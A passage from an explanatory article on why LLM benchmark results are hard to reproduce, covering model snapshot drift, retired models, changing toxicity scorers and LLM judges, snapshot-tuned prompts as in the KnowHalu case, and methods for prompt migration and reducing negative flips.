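For example, A could be LangChain's HotpotQA agent, run on the two GPT-3.5 snapshots from 2023, and B could be a hypothetical method that adds 5 points on either snapshot.

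| | March snapshot | June snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 22.8% | 14.0% |
| Method B (invented) | 27.8% | 19.0% |

If the newer paper runs B on the June snapshot and copies A's March score, B appears to be 3.8 points worse than A, although it is better on both snapshots. Comparing B's March score with A's June score overstates B's advantage. B then appears to gain 13.8 points, and even a method that did nothing would appear to gain 8.8.

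An interaction between B and the snapshot makes the gap harder to interpret. For example, B might include a parser that tolerates badly formatted commands, which would help more with a snapshot that makes more formatting errors. If B added 12 points in June instead of 5, it would score 26.0 per cent, 3.2 points above A's copied score. That gap combines the 5 points B would add without the interaction, −8.8 from drift, and 7 from the interaction. A reader who sees only 22.8 and 26.0 cannot separate these three parts.

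Running A again on the June snapshot solves most of the problem. B's real lead on that snapshot is then 26.0 − 14.0 = 12 points. A researcher needs all four scores, for A and B on each snapshot, to find out whether the lead depends on the snapshot.

This arithmetic also assumes that both papers used the same questions, prompts and scoring program. These often differ, and they can affect the score as much as the snapshot does. For example, GPT-3.5 scored 31.4 per cent on HotpotQA questions in another program.

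### Copied baselines and unnamed snapshots

Researchers who copy a baseline from an older paper know only what that paper and its code reveal about the model used, which is often too little. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers from two 2024 conferences. Eight identified the model only by terms such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT". Of the 18 papers that used OpenAI's models and seemed to come with complete code and data, 10 did not specify the snapshot in their code. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), a survey of 640 papers, also found persistent weaknesses in how researchers record versions, with modest improvement in recent years.

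Copying a baseline also usually rules out a paired comparison, because most papers print a total score without the answer to each question. On 500 questions, the unpaired margin of error on the difference between 22.8 and 19.0 per cent is about 5 points, as large as the invented method's gain.

### Attempts to repeat published results

Only 5 of the 18 studies that Angermeir and colleagues tried to reproduce were complete enough to run. The researchers repeated all or part of each experiment 15 to 30 times and checked whether the published figures fell within the range that covered 95 per cent of the new results. They partly reproduced two of the five studies and could not reproduce the other three.

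The largest gap was in a study of how well GPT-4 translates programs from one programming language to another. The original paper reported that 79.9 per cent of translations from Python worked, but Angermeir and colleagues got 45.6 to 55.3 per cent when they repeated the experiment. The paper did not name a snapshot, so they used `gpt-4-0613`. Run-to-run variation on that snapshot cannot explain the gap. A different snapshot might explain it, or the software for running the translated programs, which Angermeir and colleagues had to assemble themselves. In another study, a method that had originally beaten its baseline did worse than the baseline in two of three programming languages.

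Agreement with published results can be just as hard to interpret. About two-thirds of the results from a study of whether GPT-3.5 can find security flaws held up on retesting, although that paper named no snapshot either. But one measure ranged from 50 to 82 per cent over 30 runs, so a wide range of published figures would have counted as reproduced.

Retired models were an obstacle in 5 of the 18 studies, which made them about as common as missing files (six studies), problems with the versions of other software (six) and faults in the code (five). Angermeir and colleagues did not find that studies with a named snapshot were easier to reproduce, but with only five runnable studies they were unlikely to detect such a pattern. For at least three of the five they used `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125`, which OpenAI has since retired, so nobody can now repeat those reproductions either.

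### After a model is retired

In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, its model for writing code. In AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, Kapoor and Narayanan found 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, and considered this an undercount. Researchers could not move the work elsewhere because OpenAI had published neither the code nor the model, as The Decoder pointed out. After criticism, OpenAI let researchers apply for continued access for a limited, unspecified time.

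OpenAI advised users to switch to GPT-3.5, which kept their programs running but gave them no way to test old results. As AI Snake Oil explains, if a replication fails on a newer model, nobody can tell whether the models differ or the original paper was wrong. A second team can still measure *S*(A, new), but the difference between that score and the published *S*(A, old) combines the snapshot effect with any error in the original measurement. Later papers keep the old score in their tables without distinguishing it from scores that readers can still check.

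According to Sarkar's *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), Johnson and Obradovich (2024) reported that they could no longer resubmit the prompts from their own published study after OpenAI withdrew `text-davinci-003`. Sarkar used measurements from May and June 2026 to rank eight models hosted by a commercial service. By 17 August, the service had withdrawn four of these models and 10 of the 15 named in the paper.

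Sarkar concludes that nobody can rerun the study as specified. The models were open, so a determined reader could still run downloaded copies, but the hosted versions may have differed from the published ones.

### When the scoring service changes

Drift can also come from the tool that assigns the scores. Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, rates from 0 to 1 how likely a text is to seem toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw retrained the service from time to time without letting users choose a version or publishing a full record of the changes.

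In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the consequences by sending saved texts to Perspective again. The texts were identical, so the language models that wrote them could not have caused any difference in the scores. The first test used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers ask models to continue. Perspective had rated 21,744 of the openings as toxic by September 2020, but only 11,676 in February 2023. That is a fall of 46 per cent, although the paper gives 49.

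Many of the new ratings were clearly better. The words "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" had a toxicity score of 0.84 in the original data and 0.11 in the new. But improving the scoring tool damages comparisons as much as making it worse, because a model tested in 2023 would look less toxic than an identical one tested in 2020.

The same researchers then rescored the saved outputs of 37 models from HELM, a public benchmark that keeps adding models and was about six months old. The share of outputs rated toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank, some only because others had moved past them. OpenAI's `text-curie-001` rose from 35th place to 23rd when its share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7 to 9.0 per cent, because many models had similar scores. The least toxic models kept roughly their old positions.

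Copied baselines made the problem worse. A paper on UDDIA, a method for making models less toxic, compared it with baseline figures from a paper published at least a year earlier. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the texts together, UDDIA's main toxicity measure fell from 33.2 to 23.6 per cent, but the method looked more toxic relative to its rivals than it had in the published comparison. Part of its published advantage may have come from being scored with a newer version of Perspective.

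Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026 and is offering no help with moving to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 collections. Researchers can use these scores to study how Perspective rated those texts and to compare future tools with it. But after the shutdown, nobody will be able to get Perspective scores for a new model's output, so new models can't be added to old Perspective rankings on equal terms.

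### When the judge changes

Many benchmarks now use a hosted language model to judge other models' answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of a judge rate the same machine-learning research proposals, then compared the ratings. The table shows three updates of open-weight judges. "Top 30% replaced" is the share of the old judge's top 30 per cent of proposals that were not in the new judge's top 30 per cent.

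| Judge update | Main change in ratings | Top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient on weak and strong proposals alike | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Stricter on weak proposals, more lenient on strong ones | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of proposals received the same rating | 59% |

Part of this turnover is run-to-run variation. Turnover between versions exceeded turnover between repeated runs of one version by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

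After the Qwen update, a researcher can correct the average rating by adjusting for the judge's leniency, but this won't correct the ratings of individual proposals. No single adjustment works for Gemma, because the update moved its ratings of weak and strong proposals in opposite directions, so the researcher has to rate every proposal again with one version. The new Mistral judge is useless for this task because it gave nearly all the proposals the same rating, though it still wrote comments specific to each one.

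Zhang and Yang also tested two hosted models with named snapshots, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 rated the proposals 0.73 standard deviations lower than GPT-5.4 did. For 33 per cent of the proposals, one version's rating met the cut-off and the other's did not. If an older paper used GPT-5.4 to judge method A and a newer one used GPT-5.5 to judge method B, the change of judge would put B at a large disadvantage.

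Not every update has such an effect. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive releases of MiniMax, a hosted model, as judges on questions that people had already answered. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points, and none of the nine comparisons was statistically significant, though individual verdicts may still have changed.

### What each remedy protects against

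Researchers have proposed several safeguards, most of them cheap. Each deals with only some of these problems.

| Remedy | Protects against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Using a dated name | A moved alias | Retirement, serving changes, run-to-run variation |
| Logging the version behind an alias | Mistaking a moved alias for a method effect | The provider can still move the alias |
| Saving raw outputs | Errors in analysis, a changed judge | Faults in how the researcher obtained the outputs |
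| Rerunning baselines in the same week | Snapshot effects in copied scores | Whether the lead holds on other snapshots |
| Retesting a small fixed set | An unnoticed change in the model or judge | Small changes, changes on other kinds of question |
| Running open weights locally | Retirement, changes by a provider | Differences in hardware and software |

A dated snapshot name remains useful after the snapshot is retired, because it shows which scores in a table came from the same snapshot, but it does not guarantee identical results. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran several judge models ten times each at temperature zero and confirmed that the service reported the same version of each throughout. On one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9 per cent of its verdicts between runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13 per cent. Gemini's changes mostly averaged out, so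 its top three and top five contained the same models in every run. Ayyagari had also planned to compare two Gemini snapshots, but the older one became unavailable during the study.

Logging the model behind each alias can rule out drift as well as detect it. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, a July 2026 study, Ballı recorded that `deepseek-chat` pointed to DeepSeek-V4-Flash and `gemini-flash-latest` to Gemini 3.5 Flash throughout, so a moved alias could not have caused the differences in the study's results.

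Pozzobon and colleagues' rescoring depended on saved outputs, and without them a result can remain unexplained. When Yang and colleagues had a weak judge debate a stronger one, the accuracy of the final verdicts rose by up to 31.7 percentage points. But their program had recorded a default verdict of "A" whenever it could not parse a first reply, and they had not saved the replies. Nobody can now tell how much of the gain came from the debate and how much from replies that the program could parse in later rounds.

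Even with the complete outputs, others can check only the analysis. To repeat the experiment, they need the same model so they can draw new answers from it, perhaps to new questions or with a corrected prompt.

Running the baseline and the new method within a week of each other makes the model less likely to change between them. Rerunning a baseline often costs less than people expect. For four of the five studies that Angermeir and colleagues repeated, 30 runs cost about $30 to $40 in total. The fifth, the translation study, cost about $30 per run even after they cut it down.

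The fixed set is most useful for judges. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) keeps a set of texts with human ratings and has the current judge rate them again at regular intervals. Changes in the system under test cannot affect these texts, so if the gap between the judge's ratings and the human ones changes, the judge must have changed. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 trials and never attributed it to the system under test. A routine update might be harder to detect, because these two models are of different grades. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every new rating, raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of trials in which nothing had changed.

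A small test set is better for detecting a change than for measuring its size. On Zhang and Yang's set of 48 proposals, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, compared with 0.73 on the larger collection. The small set overstated the shift for Gemma. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 requests are enough to decide whether to adjust the ratings, start again or reject the new judge.

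Open weights offer the strongest protection against a model's retirement, and AI Snake Oil recommended them for this reason in 2023. Researchers studying GPT or Claude can't test an open model instead, but they can include one as a reference. If someone repeats the study and only the hosted model's score changes, a fault in the questions or the scoring program is less likely to be the cause.

### Failed replications without drift

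A replication can also fail when no model has changed. Sarkar asked models to list the rules and conditions in a prompt, repeated each request, and ranked the models by how closely their repeated lists matched. Sarkar then audited seven of the study's claims and assumptions. Only the claim that `gpt-oss:120b` was the least consistent model remained well supported. Another, that others could rerun the study, failed because models had been retired. The other five failed for reasons unrelated to drift.

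Some prompts had been tested in more than one round, so Sarkar had to choose which results to keep. Two reasonable rules gave different figures for four of the eight models. The lists matched perfectly in 27.6 per cent of cases under one rule and 20.5 per cent under the other. A second team with the same outputs could have used the other rule, obtained different scores and blamed the provider for the difference.

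An ambiguous tolerance had a larger effect. Sarkar examined how many runs it took for the average length of a model's lists to settle. The instructions described the tolerance as a proportion of the average, but the program used a fixed 0.05 items. The average settled before the last run in 80 of 98 cases with the proportional tolerance and in 50 with the fixed one.

Sarkar had also reported that DeepSeek's models were inaccessible. The more likely cause of the failures was the testing program, which timed out after 60 seconds, too soon for some models that reason at length. Sarkar withdrew the claim but could not confirm that the timeout was the cause, because the service had by then retired the DeepSeek model.

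Ballı describes a fault that replication did not reveal. A judge model called GLM chose the correct answer 96 per cent of the time in English but only 64 per cent in Turkish, because a five-token limit meant for the judge's one-letter verdicts had also cut short the wrong answers that another model wrote for the Turkish test. The gap persisted when the number of Turkish questions rose from 50 to 500, and a further experiment seemed to confirm it. The gap disappeared once Ballı corrected the limit. Statistical checks had not revealed the fault either, and Ballı found it only by reading the answers.

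A researcher whose replication fails can therefore start with explanations that are easy to test. If the original outputs are available, rerunning the published analysis on them shows whether it produces the published scores, and reading 15 or 20 of them, as Ballı recommends, may reveal a fault in how the original team generated them. If neither check finds a problem, the next step is to send the original questions to the original snapshot, if it still exists.

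## Methods and prompts tuned on one snapshot

A comparison can still favour the newer method when researchers rerun an old baseline on the current snapshot. The newer method's developers may have adjusted its prompts on that snapshot, while the baseline's prompts date from an earlier one. Part of the newer method's lead then comes from prompts that fit the model better.

### Why the best prompt loses some of its lead

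Developers usually choose a prompt by writing several, testing each on some questions and keeping the one that scores highest. That prompt may contain instructions that would help almost any model, but it may also happen to suit behaviours of the tested snapshot that the next one may not share.

A simple model shows how large the loss could be. Let the score of prompt *j* be

old snapshot: *m* + *gⱼ* + *hⱼ*  new snapshot: *m*′ + *gⱼ* + *h*′*ⱼ*

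where *m* and *m*′ are the average scores of all the prompts, *gⱼ* is the prompt's general quality, and *hⱼ* and *h*′*ⱼ* measure how well it fits each snapshot's habits. Suppose that *g* and *h* are independent and each has a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the developer tries 20 prompts. The standard deviation of the total is √8, or 2.8 points. The best of 20 normally distributed values lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner leads the average prompt by about 5.3 points.

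Half of that lead comes from *h*. If the new snapshot's habits are unrelated to the old one's, the winner loses about 2.6 points, even if the average prompt scores the same as before and the model has lost no ability. If the habits have a correlation of *ρ*, the expected loss is 2.6 × (1 − *ρ*), so it should be smaller after a minor update than after a switch to a new model. The loss grows with the number of prompts tried. With 100 prompts, the winner would lead by 7.1 points and lose 3.5 if the habits were unrelated.

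Fitting a prompt to one snapshot's behaviour differs from ordinary overfitting, in which the prompt fits the questions used to choose it. Testing on new questions reveals ordinary overfitting, but it can't reveal a fit to the snapshot if the test uses that same snapshot.

Models can differ greatly in how they respond to prompts. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) summarises earlier research, including a finding by Cao and colleagues that models rank the same prompts very differently, with agreement of 0.238 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Voronov and colleagues found that the best prompt templates did not carry over between models, even within one family.

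The toxicity study by Ma and colleagues allows a rough check on real updates. They tested five models from the GPT-3.5 family, including the March and June 2023 snapshots, which gives ten pairs of an older and a newer model. On the 174 GitHub discussions, the prompt that scored best on the older model beat the average of the four prompts by 3.7 points on that model and by 2.2 points on the newer one, averaged over the ten pairs. On the 1,000 online comments, the lead was 9.2 points on both, because one prompt with a detailed definition of toxicity scored best on four of the five models. This is only weak support for the theory, because there were only four prompts to choose from and the ten pairs reuse the same five models.

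### KnowHalu on two snapshots

*KnowHalu* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) provides a larger example. It introduced a method for detecting hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or do not address the question, and compared it with older prompts on two GPT-3.5 snapshots, 0613 and 1106. The test has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one hallucinated answer. The model judges each answer separately, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

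The questions and correct answers come from HotpotQA's training set, by way of an earlier benchmark, *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023). *HaluEval* added false answers written by ChatGPT. The task therefore differs from that of the HotpotQA agent, which had to find the answer itself.

The three older prompts also come from HaluEval. The plain prompt asks for a verdict, the chain-of-thought prompt also asks for reasoning, and the knowledge prompt adds relevant passages. KnowHalu divides the work into more steps. The model first checks whether the answer gives the kind of information the question asks for. It then breaks the answer into simple claims, writes a search query for each, and condenses the retrieved passages before judging the answer.

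KnowHalu condenses the passages into two forms, ordinary sentences and triplets such as ("Star Wars", was, 1977 space-themed movie). A combined version produces a verdict from each form. It uses one of them by default and switches to the other when the model's confidence is low for the first and high for the second. Zhang and colleagues tested the method with passages supplied by HaluEval and passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Each score below is the average of the share of false answers that the model caught and the share of correct answers that it accepted.

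| Method | Passages | 0613 | 1106 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | None | 60.35% | 49.65% | −10.70 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | None | 50.95% | 44.05% | −6.90 |
| Knowledge prompt | Supplied | 67.65% | 56.90% | −10.75 |
| KnowHalu, triplets | Supplied | 77.10% | 77.85% | +0.75 |
| KnowHalu, combined | Supplied | 78.70% | 80.30% | +1.60 |
| Knowledge prompt | Wikipedia | 57.55% | 53.05% | −4.50 |
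| KnowHalu, triplets | Wikipedia | 61.10% | 69.60% | +8.50 |
| KnowHalu, combined | Wikipedia | 64.70% | 72.05% | +7.35 |

The two shares the paper reports for the plain prompt on 1106, 44.1 and 55.2 per cent, average 49.65 per cent, which makes the fall 10.7 points. The paper gives the average as 48.15 per cent and so describes a fall of about 12 points.

With supplied passages, the triplet version led the knowledge prompt by 9.45 points on 0613 and by 20.95 on 1106. Of that 11.5-point increase, 10.75 points came from the knowledge prompt's decline. The paper's main results use 1106, so they show the larger lead. The choice of snapshot matters even more for the version that condenses Wikipedia passages into sentences. It scored 57.45 per cent on 0613, against 57.55 for the knowledge prompt, but led by 12.2 points on 1106.

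Zhang and colleagues report that their method gained 1 to 2 per cent on the newer snapshot, which is roughly right for the results with supplied passages. The combined version gained 1.6 points, with an unpaired 95 per cent margin of about 2.5, so there may have been no real change. With Wikipedia the gain was 7.35 points, give or take 2.9, which is much more than the 1 to 2 per cent reported.

A changed default explains only part of the plain prompt's decline. The model did become more likely to call any answer a hallucination. On 1106 it caught 44.1 per cent of the false answers, up from 37.9 on 0613, but accepted only 55.2 per cent of the correct ones, down from 82.8. If every reply was a clear yes or no, the share of correct answers it rejected rose from 17 to 45 per cent. On 1106 it therefore rejected correct and false answers at about the same rate, so with this prompt it could no longer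 tell them apart.

The chain-of-thought prompt scored 44.05 per cent on 1106, well below what guessing would score. The scoring program could have counted replies it could not read as wrong, or the model could have made a systematic error in its reasoning.

### Better use of the model, or a better fit

Zhang and colleagues suggest that their method draws more efficiently on GPT-3.5's reasoning abilities. If they developed it on the 1106 snapshot, tuning would also explain the pattern, because the method would do best on the snapshot it was made for while the older prompts became steadily more out of date.

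Zhang and colleagues do not say which model they used when they wrote the prompts, but their paper gives some clues. The main experiments use 1106 and Starling-7B, a small open-weight model. They used Starling to compare forms of search query and numbers of passages. They chose the confidence thresholds for the combined version on a separate set of 100 cases, and list only one set of GPT-3.5 thresholds, presumably for 1106.

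Those thresholds cannot be the main cause, because the triplet version shows the same pattern without using them. Combining the verdicts added 1.6 points on 0613 and 2.45 on 1106 with supplied passages, and 3.6 and 2.45 with Wikipedia, so the thresholds helped about as much on the snapshot they were probably not chosen for. Any important tuning must therefore be in the prompts, which are long and detailed. The one for writing search queries includes eight worked examples.

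The results on Starling provide a further test.

| Combined version of KnowHalu | Starling-7B | GPT-3.5, 1106 | GPT-3.5, 0613 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied passages | 80.70% | 80.30% | 78.70% |
| Wikipedia passages | 72.30% | 72.05% | 64.70% |

With Wikipedia passages, the method did equally well on the two models in the main experiments but more than 7 points worse on 0613. Tuning would produce this pattern. With supplied passages there was little difference, probably because the program returned the same passages whatever the search query. The lower score on 0613 with Wikipedia passages was therefore probably due to its queries.

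KnowHalu specifies an unusual format for queries, a specific question followed by a more general one in square brackets. If 0613 often left out the general question, the search would have returned fewer useful passages. That would be a formatting mismatch, like the one that made LangChain's parser reject GPT-4's answers in March 2023. But 0613 may also have been worse at deciding what to search for, in which case KnowHalu benefited from a real improvement in the newer snapshot. Counting how many saved queries had the right format would help decide between these explanations.

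The results with supplied passages are the best evidence for the paper's argument. The combined method varied by only 2 points across three models, while the knowledge prompt ranged from 56.9 to 67.65 per cent. Small, explicit steps may reduce the effect of differences in model behaviour on the outcome. These results support the claim that the method is robust when it has the right passages, which is narrower than the claim that it uses the model's abilities better.

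The older prompts may have been out of date even on 0613. Li and colleagues reported scores of 62.59 per cent for the plain prompt, 59.58 for chain of thought and 76.83 for the knowledge prompt. They used the alias `gpt-3.5-turbo` and first posted their paper in May 2023, before 0613 existed. All three prompts scored lower on 0613 and lower again on 1106. If Li's team developed the prompts on the earliest version, tuning would explain this decline. The comparison is imperfect because the two teams sampled the answers differently and a later revision of HaluEval added newer models. A general decline in GPT-3.5 could explain the older prompts' results but not KnowHalu's.

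### How well prompts carry over between models

Experiments in which researchers move tuned prompts between models suggest that tuning partly fits a prompt to one model's behaviour, but that the prompt can still be useful on other models.

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) optimised prompts with a program that repeatedly rewrote them and kept changes that raised the score. The researchers then tested each optimised prompt on models it was not written for. Average accuracy on chess puzzles rose in 31 of 49 pairs of models, fell in 16 and stayed the same in 2. A prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.49 to 17.59 per cent. The prompts evidently contained some advice useful to other models.

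*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found no such benefit on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another. System prompts optimised for one model lowered other models' accuracy by an average of 1.4 per cent from their ordinary baselines. These models gave the same answer with and without the prompt on 90.4 per cent of the 400 questions. The optimised prompts mostly corrected faults specific to one model and did little harm to other models.

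A prompt tuned on one model can improve another model's results without being the best prompt for it. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), researchers optimised prompts for Gemini's Flash model on a bracket-matching task. The prompts also raised the larger Pro model's success rate from 72.5 to 80 per cent, but Flash reached 91 per cent with them. The researchers acknowledge that better prompts for Pro were clearly possible. Comparing the models using only these prompts would have ranked Flash above Pro.

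Some prompts that work on one model fail completely on others. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the worked examples in prompts down to the minimum that still worked on one model, then ran each shortened prompt ten times on every other model. Most worked on other models too, but at temperature zero the prompt shortened for Qwen 2.5 32B failed on all five others. Cutting a prompt to the minimum for one model can remove text that is necessary for it to work on others.

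Formatting appears to be the least portable part of a prompt. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* examined 128,000 labelled examples and found that instructions about meaning carried over reliably between models, but provider-specific formatting and rules for output structure needed adapting. This fits the formatting failures of 2023.

These experiments moved prompts between models that often came from different companies, so they probably overstate the problem for two snapshots of one model. Minor updates can introduce few new errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* found that, with one of its two fixed prompts, Gemini 3.8 Flash got wrong only 2.3 per cent of the judgements that Gemini 3.7 Flash had got right.

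### Testing and repairing prompts before a switch

Software developers use regression tests to check that a new version of a program still does what the old one did. Ma and colleagues argue that users of hosted models need such tests too, but that the usual rule of counting any failed case as a fault would not work. Across their ten pairs of models, four prompts and two collections of text, accuracy fell in 47 of 80 comparisons, and in 33 of those it fell by more than 5 per cent. Accuracy fell in 75 per cent of updates with the simplest prompt and in 45 per cent with a prompt that included two worked examples. Even when accuracy rose, at least one previously correct answer almost always became wrong.

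They propose testing slices, or groups of similar cases, and raising an alarm only if a slice's score falls by more than a set amount. On the GitHub discussions, 90 per cent of the newly wrong answers concerned toxic texts, although only 42.5 per cent of the texts were toxic. An overall score could hide such a loss if the model improved on non-toxic texts. They also recommend recording the prompt version along with the model version, since an older prompt may work better after an update.

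The tests also have to allow for variation between runs. Ma and colleagues ran each input 20 times at a temperature of 0.7 and found that 63.8 per cent of the newly wrong answers were completely consistent across runs. Many of the changes were therefore not due to chance variation. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Cacioli, 2026) uses repeated samples to decide whether each answer has reliably changed.

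*Prompt Migration* describes how the company Tursio repairs prompts that fail on a new model. Its developers run a set of test tasks, rewrite the prompts that fail, and repeat until every task passes. They then run a separate set of regression tests and, if any fail, add new cases to the first set. The company's first migration took a couple of months, and this procedure reduced the time to a couple of weeks.

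*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), which describes a framework tested in commercial products, reports that model retirements force a migration to a new model about every 12 months. It also warns against judging a candidate model with a prompt that does not suit it. A company that tries three new models with its old prompt may simply choose the one that behaves most like the old model.

Several groups are trying to automate the repair. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) treats migration as a search for the prompt with the fewest errors on the new model, among prompts that preserve what worked in the old prompt. Without that restriction, a program that reacts only to errors can overwrite useful instructions. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) optimises prompts for both models on a few sample tasks, learns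 how the two sets differ, and rewrites prompts for new tasks in the same way. It reports consistently higher accuracy than reusing the old prompts. The ICLR framework that examined 128,000 examples matched expert-written prompts with 97 per cent less manual revision.

All of these procedures retune the prompt on the new model. They restore performance after one update but may leave the prompt just as vulnerable to the next. A developer can measure part of the risk by keeping some test cases out of the repair process and by also running each repaired prompt on the old model while it is still available. If a prompt works on both models, it at least does not depend on behaviour specific to one snapshot.

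### Training updates that keep old answers right

Developers can also try to reduce negative flips when they update a model. *MUSCLE*, by researchers at Apple and the University of California, San Diego, does this for models given extra training on one task. That training produces an adapter, a small set of added weights. When the base model changes, the developer normally trains a new adapter from the same examples, and negative flips result.

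MUSCLE trains the new adapter further, using probabilities from both the old and new models. For each token in a training example, if the adapter's current prediction is correct, MUSCLE trains the adapter to match the probabilities of the ordinary new model. Otherwise, it trains the adapter to match those of the old model. The finished system needs only the new model and its adapter. In the table, negative flips are a share of all questions.

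| Update | Test | Accuracy: old, new, with MUSCLE | Negative flips: new, with MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2 | HellaSwag | 72.7%, 72.9%, 79.5% | 10.3%, 6.1% |
| Llama 1 to 2 | GSM8K | 24.5%, 33.1%, 36.7% | 8.5%, 7.6% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | HellaSwag | 69.8%, 78.0%, 77.9% | 3.1%, 3.3% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | GSM8K | 30.0%, 48.2%, 50.7% | 5.9%, 4.2% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5 | GSM8K | 3.4%, 30.0%, 27.0% | 2.0%, 2.0% |

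MUSCLE's best result is on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible ending for a passage. The Llama update barely changed the score, but about a tenth of all questions went from right to wrong. MUSCLE reduced the number of these negative flips by 40 per cent. Part of that reduction comes from higher accuracy, because a more accurate model makes fewer errors of every kind. But MUSCLE reduced total errors by only 24 per cent, so the larger fall in negative flips shows that it also preserved some of the old model's correct answers.

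It is less clear how much of the effect came from the old model's guidance and how much from extra training, because every training rule compared on PIQA, another multiple-choice test, used the old model. The method also did little when the new model was far better than the old one. From Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, it lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 3 points and prevented almost no flips, which is unsurprising since Phi 1 had few correct answers to preserve.

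Later work applies the idea to other kinds of training. *FlipGuard* (2024) deals with preference training, in which a model learns to give answers that people prefer. It keeps the model close to its earlier version on cases where its answers would otherwise get worse. In tests with two training methods, four preference datasets and six benchmarks, it reduced negative flips and improved overall performance. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) addresses classifiers that gain new categories, rather than language models. It tries to keep the old categories well separated, though the classifier may then learn the new ones less thoroughly.

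These methods require access to the weights, so users of a hosted model depend on its provider to apply them. The provider could protect only the kinds of task it included in training, and those probably wouldn't include tasks that rely on a researcher's unusual search format or parser.

### An experiment to separate robustness from tuning

The KnowHalu results would be easier to interpret if a team had developed the method separately on each snapshot and tested both versions on both. Let *T*(*i*, *j*) be the score on snapshot *j* of the version developed on snapshot *i*. The average advantage of testing a method on the snapshot used to develop it is

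½ [ *T*(old, old) + *T*(new, new) − *T*(old, new) − *T*(new, old) ]

A change that makes the new snapshot better or worse for both versions cancels out. In the table, the version Zhang and colleagues published is assumed to have been developed on 1106, and the two results for a version developed on 0613 are invented. The scores are for the combined method with Wikipedia passages.

| Version of KnowHalu | Tested on 0613 | Tested on 1106 |
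|---|---|---|
| Published | 64.7% | 72.05% |
| Developed on 0613, if tuning explains the gain (invented) | 72% | 65% |
| Developed on 0613, if 1106 is more able (invented) | 65% | 72% |

In the middle row, each version does best on its own snapshot, and the advantage is about 7 points. In the last row, both versions do better on 1106, and the advantage is close to zero. A real result would probably lie between these two cases.

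The older prompts need the same treatment. If a few hours of revision restored the knowledge prompt's score on 1106 to the 67.65 per cent it had on 0613, the combined method's lead with supplied passages would shrink from 23.4 points to about 12.7. Each method should get the same number of attempts, and the final test should use questions nobody saw during development. Several people or programs should develop each version independently, because otherwise one lucky prompt could decide the result.

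Since OpenAI has retired both GPT-3.5 snapshots, the experiment would now need an open-weight pair such as Llama 3 and 3.1.
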